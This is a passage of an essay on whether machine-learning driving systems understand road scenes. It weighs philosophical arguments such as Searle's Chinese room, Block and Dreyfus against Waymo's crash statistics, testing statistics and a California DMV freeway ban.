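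If a sentence the model writes has no effect on the path it plans, how much that matters depends on what one means by understanding. It matters very little on the behavioural and internal-model accounts, since the path and the predictions behind it can be sound without the sentence. It matters much more on Brandom's account, which ties understanding to the use of reasons. If a model writes "yield to the worker" but would have planned the same path after writing the opposite, it has not used that reason, even if it yields.

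## Does learning from patterns rule out understanding?

Counterfactual tests assume that evidence could show whether a driving system understands anything. Searle denied this for every system that works only by running a program, and other critics have argued that learning from patterns leaves out something a driver needs. Their opponents reply that people learn from patterns too. Both sides tend to run together three conclusions:

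- A system that only learns patterns could never understand a road scene.
- Such a system could understand road scenes, but none does so yet.
- Present systems understand some road scenes and not others.

Incident reports hardly help to show that machine-learning systems can never understand the road, because one car driving into a closed lane doesn't mean every later car will too. They matter a great deal to claims about present systems, but those claims go out of date. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in 2022 that machine learning was still very far from human reliability at driving (quoted in *Beyond World Models*, 2025). He suggested that people and animals may do better because they learn internal models of how the world works. He was criticising the systems of 2022 and proposing how to build better ones, not claiming that nobody could.

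### The Chinese room in a car

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out when other symbols come in, and he matches them purely by shape. Without his knowing it, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and he hands out answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

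1. A computer program manipulates symbols by their form alone.
2. A person could carry out every step of such a program without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. Running a program is therefore never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle was discussing a program that answered questions about restaurant stories, but he meant his argument to cover any program. It applies whether engineers wrote the rules or training produced them. With enough paper, someone could do a driving network's arithmetic by hand and get a steering angle without learning that the numbers came from a street. "My car and my adding machine, on the other hand, understand nothing," Searle wrote. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood French less well than English and German less well than French, but he thought a computer had none.

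According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, like a processor in a car, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That answer works only if the man must share any understanding that occurs inside him. Supporters of the systems reply deny this, and the example doesn't prove it. The example also understates how much work is involved. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about 317 years to run a ten-billion-parameter network once, and a car needs the result in a fraction of a second. Few people have reliable intuitions about whether a process like that could amount to understanding.

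Deciding what belongs to the system is also a practical problem. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook on language models that act, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) ask whether researchers should study the model alone, the system around it, or the environment as well. A Waymo car sometimes acts on answers from remote staff. If those staff count as part of the system, part of it understands school buses in Searle's full sense. Even so, one of them gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus in January 2026.

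The robot reply fits a car better. On this view, a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera for eyes and motors for limbs, because its symbols would then have causal links to the world. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out control the motors, but he doesn't know this and still matches symbols by their shapes.

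This shows that the man learns nothing from the camera, but it is less clear that it shows anything about the robot. Suppose a value inside a driving system rises whenever a road worker is in view, and this rise slows the car. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses several theories of meaning on which such a value can represent workers because of what it does and because training selected it for doing so. The value can also be wrong, for instance if it rises for a scarecrow in a yellow vest. Searle would say that the value still means nothing to the car.

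The disagreement is thus about functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether in neurons or transistors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes functionalism as the view Searle argues against. A driving test could not settle whether functionalism is right.

Searle thought some machines can think, since he counted brains as machines. He also thought people might one day build something else with the same causal powers, perhaps using different chemistry.

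### Success and how it comes about

Dennett defends machine understanding by starting from how people judge one another. A passenger decides that a taxi driver understands roadworks by watching the driver deal with them, without examining the driver's brain. If reliable, flexible success is enough to credit a person with understanding, anyone who demands more from a machine should explain why.

Searle considered a similar reply and answered that the question is what people attribute to one another when they attribute a mind, not how they know the mind is there. But he conceded that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind until we found out how it worked. So he thought the behaviour would stop being evidence of a mind once we discovered that a program produced it, and Dennett disagreed.

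The philosopher Ned Block gave a reason for examining a system's internal workings that doesn't depend on Searle's views about brains. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he argued that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently. His example was a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table that people filled in beforehand, so any intelligence in the replies belongs to those people.

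Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objected that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, rather than its inner workings. Someone testing a car would do much the same thing on either view. They would look for scenes that nobody entered in the table, because a real table has gaps.

A common complaint about robotaxis is that a car fails at a ramp closure, a row of cones or a school bus, the company adds that case, and the car then fails at the next one. Hogan expects this to continue, and writes that "recall by recall, we'll turn these Waymos into upstanding citizens". If each repair only adds one more entry to a lookup table, the software is becoming more like Block's machine, and its growing success is little evidence of understanding.

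The complaint can't be literally true. Suppose a car checks just ten yes-or-no features of a scene, such as whether a worker is present and whether the sign reads STOP, once a second for 30 seconds. There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible histories, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any system that drives at all must therefore treat vast numbers of different histories as alike. The real worry is that it groups them too narrowly, so that each repair covers little beyond the case that prompted it.

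That worry can be measured. The statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how often something new will turn up. If a fleet has met N work zones, and n₁ kinds of work zone have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is roughly

n₁ / N

To use made-up figures, if 100 kinds of work zone each appear only once in 2,000 encounters, about 5 per cent of future encounters will involve new kinds. A lookup table of past cases would fail in nearly all of these. If the cars fail in only 0.5 per cent of all encounters, they must be handling at least nine in ten of the new ones correctly. The result depends on how finely testers divide work zones into kinds, and a car that stops whenever it is unsure will get some of them right without understanding the scene. Still, this would be much better evidence than a list of recalls.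 Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes looks as if its cars are slowly adding cases to such a table, but nobody outside the company has the counts needed to check.

Hogan adds that people also work such things out as they come up. A learner driver who stalls at a roundabout hears a horn, gets advice from the instructor and does better next time. Learning from cases and correction therefore isn't evidence of a lack of understanding.

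People do seem to need far fewer cases. Hogan needed only one traffic break, and no instructor, to respond sensibly. But a 30-year-old driver has 30 years of other experience to draw on. *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), a University of Copenhagen report on research by Barry Brown and his colleagues, traces the skill of giving way to social interactions that start when a child begins to walk. A fair comparison would count that experience, as well as the text and images that a vision-language model processed before its first road scene.

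### Does compression produce a model of the world?

If a driving network can't store every case, it has to compress them. Some researchers argue that this is how understanding gets in:

1. A network has far too little capacity to memorise everything it must predict.
2. The most compact way to predict events is to represent what causes them.
3. Training a network to predict therefore pushes it towards a model of those causes.

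In a 2023 passage quoted in *Beyond World Models*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said he was comfortable saying that language models understand the world to some extent, though he accepted that no agreed test separates real understanding from its appearance. His main evidence was Othello-GPT, a network trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it.

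Beckmann and Queloz give further evidence from an effect called grokking, in which a network spends a long time apparently just memorising its training examples, then abruptly starts getting new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as though a short rule had replaced a long list. They also describe a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, that responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers forced this activity to ten times its usual maximum, the model's replies described it as the bridge.

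This is good evidence against the claim that prediction can only produce surface statistics, but it doesn't show that a given network has modelled the causes that matter to a driver. Shortcuts such as the brake light on the dashboard also compress data. The network trained on New York taxi routes predicted valid turns even though its internal map was incoherent.

Rare causes are a particular problem, and a calculation shows why. The principle of minimum description length says that the best model minimises the number of bits needed to store the model plus the number needed to correct its errors. Suppose storing a rule about traffic officers takes 5,000 bits. Suppose also that the rule raises the predicted probability of a driver's correct response from 1 to 99 per cent whenever an officer overrides a green light. Each such scene then saves

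log₂(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits

so the rule pays for itself only after about 750 scenes. If officers override one green light in 10,000, that means recording about 7.5 million green lights. (The inputs are invented, and real training doesn't minimise this sum exactly.) Compression therefore gives a network much less reason to model an officer's authority than to model lanes or braking, unless it has already learned about police from other material.

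The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends learned abstraction on different grounds, placing neural networks in the tradition of Locke and Hume, who held that the mind forms general ideas from particular experiences. In his account, successive layers of an image network remove differences of angle, size and lighting until the network represents many views of one kind of thing similarly. On this view, the network does more than store pictures, and nobody has to supply the general idea in advance.

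Smoothing over differences between images seems to be enough for a network to learn to group traffic cones, which look alike. A STOP paddle, a raised arm and a patrol car parked across two lanes look nothing alike, but all three mean that drivers should wait. A network could still learn to group them, though not by smoothing over differences between images. It would have to learn from drivers, who respond to all three in similar ways, and from the great deal people have written about them.

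Beckmann and Queloz think crude mechanisms can remain in a model alongside sophisticated ones, so the useful question is which kind carries out a given task. A driving network might use a sound model of braking distances but rely on a crude association for flaggers. Understanding some scenes but not others would then mean handling them with different kinds of mechanism, though their evidence comes from language models, not cars.

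### What matters in a scene nobody planned for

Dreyfus thought relevance was the great obstacle to artificial intelligence. What matters depends on the situation, so a rule about what matters needs a further rule for when to apply it. That rule needs another, and so on without end. He concluded that people can't be picking out what matters by following rules, and that a machine that only follows rules will sooner or later miss something that matters.

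A robotaxi might reach a street that a film crew has half closed. An actor in police uniform stands among the parked vans with one hand raised, while a steward with a city badge directs the real traffic. The robotaxi should ignore the actor and obey the steward. An engineer could add a rule that uniforms don't count near film cameras. But news crews bring cameras to real crashes, so the rule would need an exception for them, and the system would need a way to tell a news crew from a film crew.

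This is a serious difficulty for hand-written rules, including rules for when an officer's order stops applying. It applies less directly to neural networks, because nobody writes a list of what matters. Training adjusts how strongly each part of the input affects the output, and that effect can vary with the rest of the scene. Dreyfus recognised that neural networks avoid the endless list of rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without sharing human bodies and needs.

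Experiments can address his doubt, and the results so far are mixed. InternVL3 8B identified hazards at junctions well, though some other small models did not, so a network can learn which features are relevant, at least in familiar kinds of scene. The film set is a harder test because the uniform, which nearly always matters, doesn't matter there, and the reason is the camera, which almost never matters.

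### Expectation against evidence

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argued that machine learning systems such as neural networks use only bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from what the senses or sensors deliver. People also use top-down reasoning, which fills in what is missing from knowledge and expectation, as when a driver recognises a stop sign half covered by leaves or works out where a lane runs under snow. Cummings argued that uncertain scenes need both, so machine learning will fail when uncertainty is high.

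She arranged driving tasks in four levels of increasing uncertainty: skills, such as staying in a lane; rules, such as stopping at a stop sign; knowledge; and expertise. Her example of a task requiring expertise was a junction with several conflicting signs. A work zone where cones conflict with the painted line would presumably rank near that level.

Drivers clearly fill in gaps, but the claim that neural networks can't was too strong even in 2021. Engineers had already trained BERT, for example, by hiding words in a text and having it fill them in from the context.

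One of Cummings's own later examples also counts against it. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an article for IEEE Spectrum, she describes a car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi business, that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and it rejected accurate lidar data on the bus's position. It used an expectation to fill in the scene but gave that expectation too much weight.

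What the software got wrong was the balance between expectation and evidence. A standard way to combine an expected distance p with a measured distance m is

x = (p/σₚ² + m/σₘ²) / (1/σₚ² + 1/σₘ²)

where σₚ and σₘ are the typical errors of the expectation and the measurement. Suppose the software expects the back of the bus to be 20 metres away and lidar measures 14. If the expectation is typically out by 1 metre and the lidar by 0.1, the combined estimate is about 14.1 metres. If the software wrongly treats its expectation as accurate to 0.05 metres, the estimate is 18.8, and the car brakes too late. (The figures are invented.) The formula is the same in both cases, and only the misplaced confidence differs.

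A similar balancing act is central to the British philosopher Andy Clark's account of the human mind. In his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with the actual input, and corrects itself, giving more weight to whichever it treats as more reliable. If Clark is right, and people understand things, then relying on prediction doesn't by itself rule out understanding.

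That argument is valid, but it only removes an objection and doesn't show that any particular driving system understands anything. Prediction alone isn't enough, since a tide table predicts the tides without understanding them. Neuroscientists also disagree about the theory, and Clark ties prediction closely to a living body that acts to keep itself alive. Someone who thinks understanding requires having something to lose could accept everything he says about the brain and still deny that a car understands.

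Cummings's other cases vary in strength. In one, a lorry driver reversed slowly towards a driverless shuttle, expecting it to back up, and the two collided. Cummings blames the shuttle's inability to understand the driver's intent. But she also notes that the shuttle could not reverse, so understanding alone would not have got it out of the way.

Her example of a Cruise car turning left in June 2022 is better. The software predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to do so, and the Cruise car stopped in the other car's path halfway across the junction. A good internal model would have ruled out that prediction because it conflicted with simple physics.

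In *Q&A* (2026), an interview with Physics Today, Cummings stressed a different problem, that neural networks are unpredictable by design. She pointed out that a language model may answer the same question differently the second time. This unpredictability is a reason for caution about putting such a system in charge of a car, but it is weaker evidence that the system lacks understanding. Much of the variation comes from software designed to pick at random among likely words. A driving system's planner can instead take the path it scores best every time.

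### Taking turns

When cones close one of two lanes, drivers usually take turns merging, often without signs or signals. One driver hangs back a little to offer a gap, and another moves up. Brown and Laurier (2017), in *The Trouble with Autopilots*, used public videos to study how drivers communicate through their cars' movements and interpret those of other cars. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, writes that road users combine such movements to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences.

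One can argue from this that driving systems miss part of what is going on. Road users often settle who goes first through movements that mean something to each other. Software that treats a gap only as a distance, and its own movement only as a way of getting somewhere, will not account for what those movements mean or what its own movement communicates.

Vice, reporting on Brown's earlier work, describes a video in which a human driver took the space between two self-driving cars as an invitation to merge, when the software was only keeping a safe distance. In another video, a Google car crept forward at a four-way stop to signal that it was about to go, but not far enough for the other driver to notice.

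A later video, described by the University of Copenhagen, shows a family of four waiting at a kerb. As a driverless car slowed, the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When they began to cross, it started to move, and they jumped back onto the pavement. A human driver would have treated the stop as an offer to let the family cross, and would have felt bound by it once they stepped out.

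These clips show that such failures happen, but not how often, because people choose what to upload to YouTube. Only nine of the 93 videos in the earlier collection showed Google's self-driving cars. Most showed Tesla's Autopilot, which assists a human driver. The family at the kerb comes from a 2023 study of 18 hours of footage. Brown still considered timing a major weakness in 2026, according to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*. He describes self-driving cars that take a long time to decide at four-way junctions, set off at the same time as somebody else, and then stop again.

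Stopping doesn't solve the problem, because other people interpret a stop too. Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed driverless shuttle buses, says in the same article that "in human interaction, there is no 'time-out mode'". She argues that if people make room for a car, it should take the opportunity quickly.

*Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (Cefkin and Vinkhuyzen, 2016) describes how Nissan hired social scientists to study road users, and how difficult it was to translate social practices into something an algorithm could use. Brown has said that designers have to describe everything that drivers take for granted. They do if they write the rules by hand, but a network trained on human driving can learn habits that nobody has described.

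Designers can also build the two-way exchange in directly. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents an algorithm that adjusts to the other driver's behaviour in line with familiar social norms. The algorithm is based on data from people at junctions where it was unclear who should go first.

A planner can use its own movement as a signal if it predicts how others will respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car waiting to merge gets a new chance every three seconds. Another driver lets it in 30 per cent of the time when it sits still and 80 per cent when it edges forward. Its average wait is 3/0.3 = 10 seconds if it sits still and 3/0.8 = 3.75 seconds if it edges forward, so the planner would edge forward, much as people do. It would be using the signal correctly without any notion of courtesy. Whether it understood the exchange would depend on what else it did, such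 as giving way to the next driver in turn or staying put after letting a family step into the road.

So the social argument is about current systems in scenes that call for negotiation. It would apply to every possible system only if taking part in a negotiation required being a person, or at least being something that other people treat as one. The videos show that people try to treat these cars as partners and that the cars sometimes fail to respond as a partner would, but they don't show that negotiation has this requirement.

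### Could not, do not, or not everywhere

The table gives the most that each argument could establish if its premises are true, and what might change the verdict.

| Argument | What it could establish | What evidence could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | No system understands just by running a program | None from driving |
| Relevance | Hand-written rules will miss what matters in some new scenes; learned systems may too | Results from scenes where the usual cues mislead, such as the film set |
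| No top-down reasoning | Some systems handle uncertain scenes badly | Tests that set expectation against sensor data, or hide more and more of a sign |
| Driving as social activity | Present systems fail in some negotiations | Failure rates from whole fleets instead of chosen clips |
| Repair by repair | Lessons carry over poorly from one scene to the next | Failure rates in new kinds of scene, before and after a repair |
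| Reliable success | A system understands the scenes it handles reliably and flexibly | Failures when testers vary those scenes |
| Compression and learned abstraction | A system could understand, and may do so where its training favoured a good model | Changes to the internal model that alter the car's path as they should |
| The predictive brain | Prediction doesn't rule out understanding | Neuroscience, more than driving |

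Only the Chinese room argument supports the claim that no machine-learning driving system could understand, and it does so by treating everything a car does as irrelevant. Anyone who accepts it should also deny that present cars understand any scenes, because on Searle's view they understand nothing. For everyone else, whether present cars understand some scenes or none yet depends on the evidence and on how far understanding can be divided into parts.

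On Brandom's account, nobody can have just one concept, so a car that ignores what cones imply about people on foot has a gap in its concept of a lane as well as in its concept of a cone. A learner who has never met a traffic break also has a gap in their concept of a lane, but an instructor wouldn't say that the learner understands nothing about lanes. The instructor would want to know how much else the learner gets wrong for the same reason. If a car has driven between cones into a closed lane, testers can check whether it also misjudges a lane closed by a fallen tree, a fire hose or a line of parked police cars.

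## Is a good crash record enough without understanding?

A driving instructor looks for gaps in a learner's understanding because they can cause crashes. If a fleet of self-driving cars already crashes far less often than human drivers do, one can argue that gaps in the software's understanding no longer matter. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it helped patients. Similarly, a pedestrian benefits from a car that doesn't hit them, whether or not its software understands what a pedestrian is.

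Waiting for automated cars to understand what they see could also lead to more injuries. In its safety data FAQ, Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In the model, releasing automated cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more injuries than waiting years until they were much safer.

### The record so far

According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), Waymo released an analysis in September 2026 of its driverless miles up to the end of June. Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million miles in five urban areas. Its published rates imply about 182 crashes that injured someone, regardless of fault, compared with about 1,023 for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, or 82 per cent fewer. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the figures are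 about 3 and 58, or 95 per cent fewer.

If the crashes were independent events, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be roughly 79 to 85 per cent for all injury crashes and 85 to 99 per cent for serious ones. These intervals account only for chance, not for any error in the human baseline.

To build that baseline, Waymo uses police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the number of injury crashes involving human drivers, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

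*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, covers the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 per cent lower than that of human drivers, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

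In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They decided that 22 per cent would or might have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same urban areas.

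The table's second and third columns give Waymo's figures for injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. The last column gives the IIHS ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate, for crashes of any severity that people would report. A ratio below 1 means Waymo's rate was lower.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | IIHS ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,023 | 182 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
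| Vehicles at intersections (IIHS: side-on or at an angle) | 404 | 15 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The last two IIHS ratios are based on one crash and three crashes, so they show very little. The rear-end figures are more reliable, and they show that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did.

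Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. It also had 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety equipment, so having newer cars explains little of the difference.

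### Where the comparison is weakest

The human baseline for San Francisco is the most doubtful. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's baseline for injury crashes nearly matches the IIHS one in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it is about 4.6 per million miles, compared with 1.27 for IIHS. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice is probably fairer, because dense streets have more crashes. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,023 crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers.

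A much harsher comparison would apply the IIHS human rates to all four cities in that study, with no correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury rate would still be about 53 per cent lower than the human rate, instead of 82 per cent lower.

IIHS also had to rely on descriptions the companies wrote. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model judge similar descriptions. The model classed 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment as not worth reporting because the text never mentioned the airbag. IIHS avoided that mistake by checking a separate airbag entry, but it may have missed other crashes. If it missed as many as it counted, the overall ratio would be 0.64, still in Waymo's favour.

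Another difficulty is that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An empty car has nobody inside to hurt. In the crashes Jang compared, 28 per cent of those with driverless cars caused an injury, against 66 per cent of those with human drivers, and empty cars explained about 42 per cent of that gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and that crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82 per cent rarer, which is a good answer to the charge that empty seats explain the record.

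Someone choosing between a robotaxi and their own car, though, could reasonably count the empty miles the robotaxi drives to reach them. If half of its miles are empty, its crash rate per passenger mile is twice its rate per mile driven, and an 82 per cent reduction becomes 64 per cent.

The baseline also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues think this is a legitimate comparison with how people actually drive, but they warn that beating the baseline doesn't make a fleet safe. Waymo says it can't calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. These rates don't apply to other robotaxi companies, which don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their own.

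### What the average leaves out

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars drove into closed lanes. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human crash rates for freeways so that later comparisons can include them, but Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for that. Including freeways would not have revealed the closed-lane problem, because a crash rate counts only collisions and Waymo reported none from the 24 closed-lane events. It also reported none from the school-bus fault that led to its 2025 recall.

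Even misreadings that cause crashes may barely change the average crash rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car meets a traffic officer once every 10,000 miles, misreads one officer in a hundred, and injures someone in one misreading out of twenty. This would add 0.05 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's present rate of 0.67, reducing its advantage over human drivers only from 82 to 81 per cent, although anyone who learned that the cars misread one officer in a hundred would want them off the road.

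To judge how well cars handle officers, one has to count encounters with officers. Suppose a car misreads each one with probability p. The chance of no misreadings in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. A clean record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the highest failure rate still compatible with the record is about

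p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 500 encounters without a mistake, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent, or one in 167. After 50,000, it could be as high as 0.006 per cent, or one in about 16,700. A fleet that met 200 officers a day (another invented figure) would misread more than one a day at the first rate and about one every 83 days at the second. The real rates might be far lower, but the clean records alone couldn't show that.

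Waymo's record with officers includes one failure, in which a car drove on after losing sight of an officer and had a collision. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so 50,000 encounters would support a limit of one failure in about 10,500. Waymo has not published the number of encounters, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual limit.

The rule also assumes that the next 50,000 officers will be like the last 50,000 and that the software will stay the same. Waymo's crash statistics combine all the software versions it has used, which is normal in car safety research and gives larger samples. But the results then partly reflect software that is no longer in use, and the school-bus fault of 2025 came with a new release.

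### When every car makes the same mistake

The rule of three also assumes that encounters are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet. Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones five times on 19 April 2026 and seven times on 18 May. In the recall report NHTSA published, Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect. They all ran software with the same fault, so a scene that caused an error in one car could cause the same error in another.

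Suppose 100 vehicles pass a lane closure every night, and each has a 1 per cent chance of entering it. If human drivers are at the wheel and make mistakes independently, one vehicle enters per night on average, and five or more enter on about one night in 300. Now suppose all 100 run identical software that misreads one closure in a hundred. The average is still one per night, but no vehicles enter on 99 nights out of 100, and on the other night all 100 enter a closure where the same road crew is working.

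Neither case is quite realistic. Badly placed cones can mislead many human drivers, and people follow the car ahead. Robotaxis reach a closure at different times and in different traffic, so some may handle it correctly. Waymo's events look closer to the shared-failure case than one would expect from human drivers, though the company hasn't said how many of its cars passed the same closures correctly.

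A clean record is also weaker evidence when cars share the same failures. If 50,000 encounters with officers took place at only 500 junctions, and every car behaved the same way at any one junction, the encounters would count as roughly 500 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate would go back up from 0.006 to 0.6 per cent.

Shared software also has the advantage that a company can quickly change how its whole fleet drives. Waymo installed its June update on every affected car within two weeks, and it has twice taken the whole fleet off freeways during an investigation. Retraining every human driver in Phoenix would take far longer. However, the autumn entries show that if an update leaves a problem unfixed, every car still has it.

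### How people do in the same places

Human drivers are a poor standard in construction zones. Sahu and colleagues cite FHWA figures showing that 891 people died in US work zones in 2022. Most were drivers or passengers, and 145 were pedestrians or cyclists.

By the same figures, there is about one work-zone death per 4 billion vehicle-miles of all driving, not just driving through work zones. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 0.07 work-zone deaths in the distance Waymo has covered, so we could learn almost nothing from a record with no deaths. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 12 billion miles without a work-zone death, 44 times its total so far, to show that its rate was no higher than the human one. Counting how often cars enter closed lanes would be far more informative, but we would need a matching count for human drivers.

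People also illegally pass stopped school buses around 40 million times per school year in the United States, according to recent estimates by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services. The association bases these estimates on illegal passes that bus drivers count on a single day. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so this is roughly 12 illegal passes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have made about 260 in the 21 million miles that Waymo has driven in Austin, where the school district documented 19 by Waymo cars.

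This doesn't prove that Waymo does better. The district probably missed some violations, and robotaxis may do more of their driving when and where there are few school buses. The association counts the drivers who pass a stopped bus but not those who stop, so it can't calculate how often drivers fail to stop. But the figures don't support the idea that a human driver would reliably have stopped.

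The other scenes lack baselines. There seems to be no national count of how often drivers disobey traffic officers. Waymo's pedestrian figures don't separate children from adults. The girl hit in Santa Monica is presumably included in the seven injury crashes with pedestrians.

Nearly all drivers who pass a stopped school bus know what its flashing lights mean. They pass it because they are late, are looking at a phone, or think they can get by before anyone steps out. Understanding a scene therefore doesn't guarantee good driving, and a car that understood every scene would still need a good record before anyone should ride in it.

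### What understanding would add

If a car has a good record, understanding would mainly add a reason to expect success in scenes the car has not met. Doctors had decades of good experience with aspirin before they linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children. Knowing how a drug works can suggest which patients to worry about before any of them fall ill. Similarly, if engineers know that a car waits because it has registered that an officer is holding its lane, and not because it has matched the shape of a raised arm, they can expect it to wait for an officer who signals with a torch.

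Waymo says its cars have already encountered the hard situations. By its account, they have hundreds of human lifetimes of experience, counting simulation, so a pedestrian running out from behind a parked car is now routine. The company also argues that its crash rate could not be so low if the cars failed in many of the difficult situations a person faces in a lifetime.

This argument is convincing for dangers that recur. If a fleet has met thousands of people stepping out from behind parked cars and has seldom hit one, there are good grounds for trusting it with the next. The argument is weaker for scenes that are rare even in hundreds of lifetimes of driving, or that seldom end in a crash when a car gets them wrong. It is also weaker when the mix of scenes changes, such as when a company adds freeways or another city. IIHS found Waymo's crash rate 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix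 but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

A defender of testing can reply that the tests should then include unfamiliar scenes. That is right, and a small calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a car has learned a general rule about officers or a shortcut. With the rule, it fails one time in 10,000 in any scene. With the shortcut, it fails one time in 1,000 in ordinary scenes and one time in five in unusual ones. (All these figures are invented.)

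| Evidence, with no failures | Chance that the car has the general rule |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| 500 ordinary encounters | 61% |
| 5,000 ordinary encounters | 99% |
| 20 scenes varied on purpose to defeat the shortcut | 99% |

Twenty well-chosen scenes are about as informative here as 5,000 ordinary ones. Wide testing can therefore justify as much confidence as understanding would, provided the testers choose scenes where a shortcut would fail. But on the behavioural and internal-model accounts, such tests are tests of understanding, so the two sides then disagree mostly about the word "understanding".

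The testers have to guess what the shortcut might be. A car could pass all twenty scenes and still rely on something they never thought to vary, such as a patrol car parked nearby every time. Looking inside the software can show which parts of the scene change the planned path, and so which scenes to try next.

Whether a good crash record is enough depends on the road. For a passenger crossing Phoenix on ordinary streets, the record is strong evidence, and insisting on understanding as well would mean turning down a ride that is probably safer than driving. A road worker behind a row of cones on a freeway has no such record, because Waymo's comparison doesn't include freeways. Waymo can't collect the missing freeway data as long as its cars stay off freeways.

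## What do operators and regulators do about scenes a system may misread?

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from driving on the state's freeways without a person at the wheel. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department considered these operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that before the cars can return, Waymo must provide evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain.

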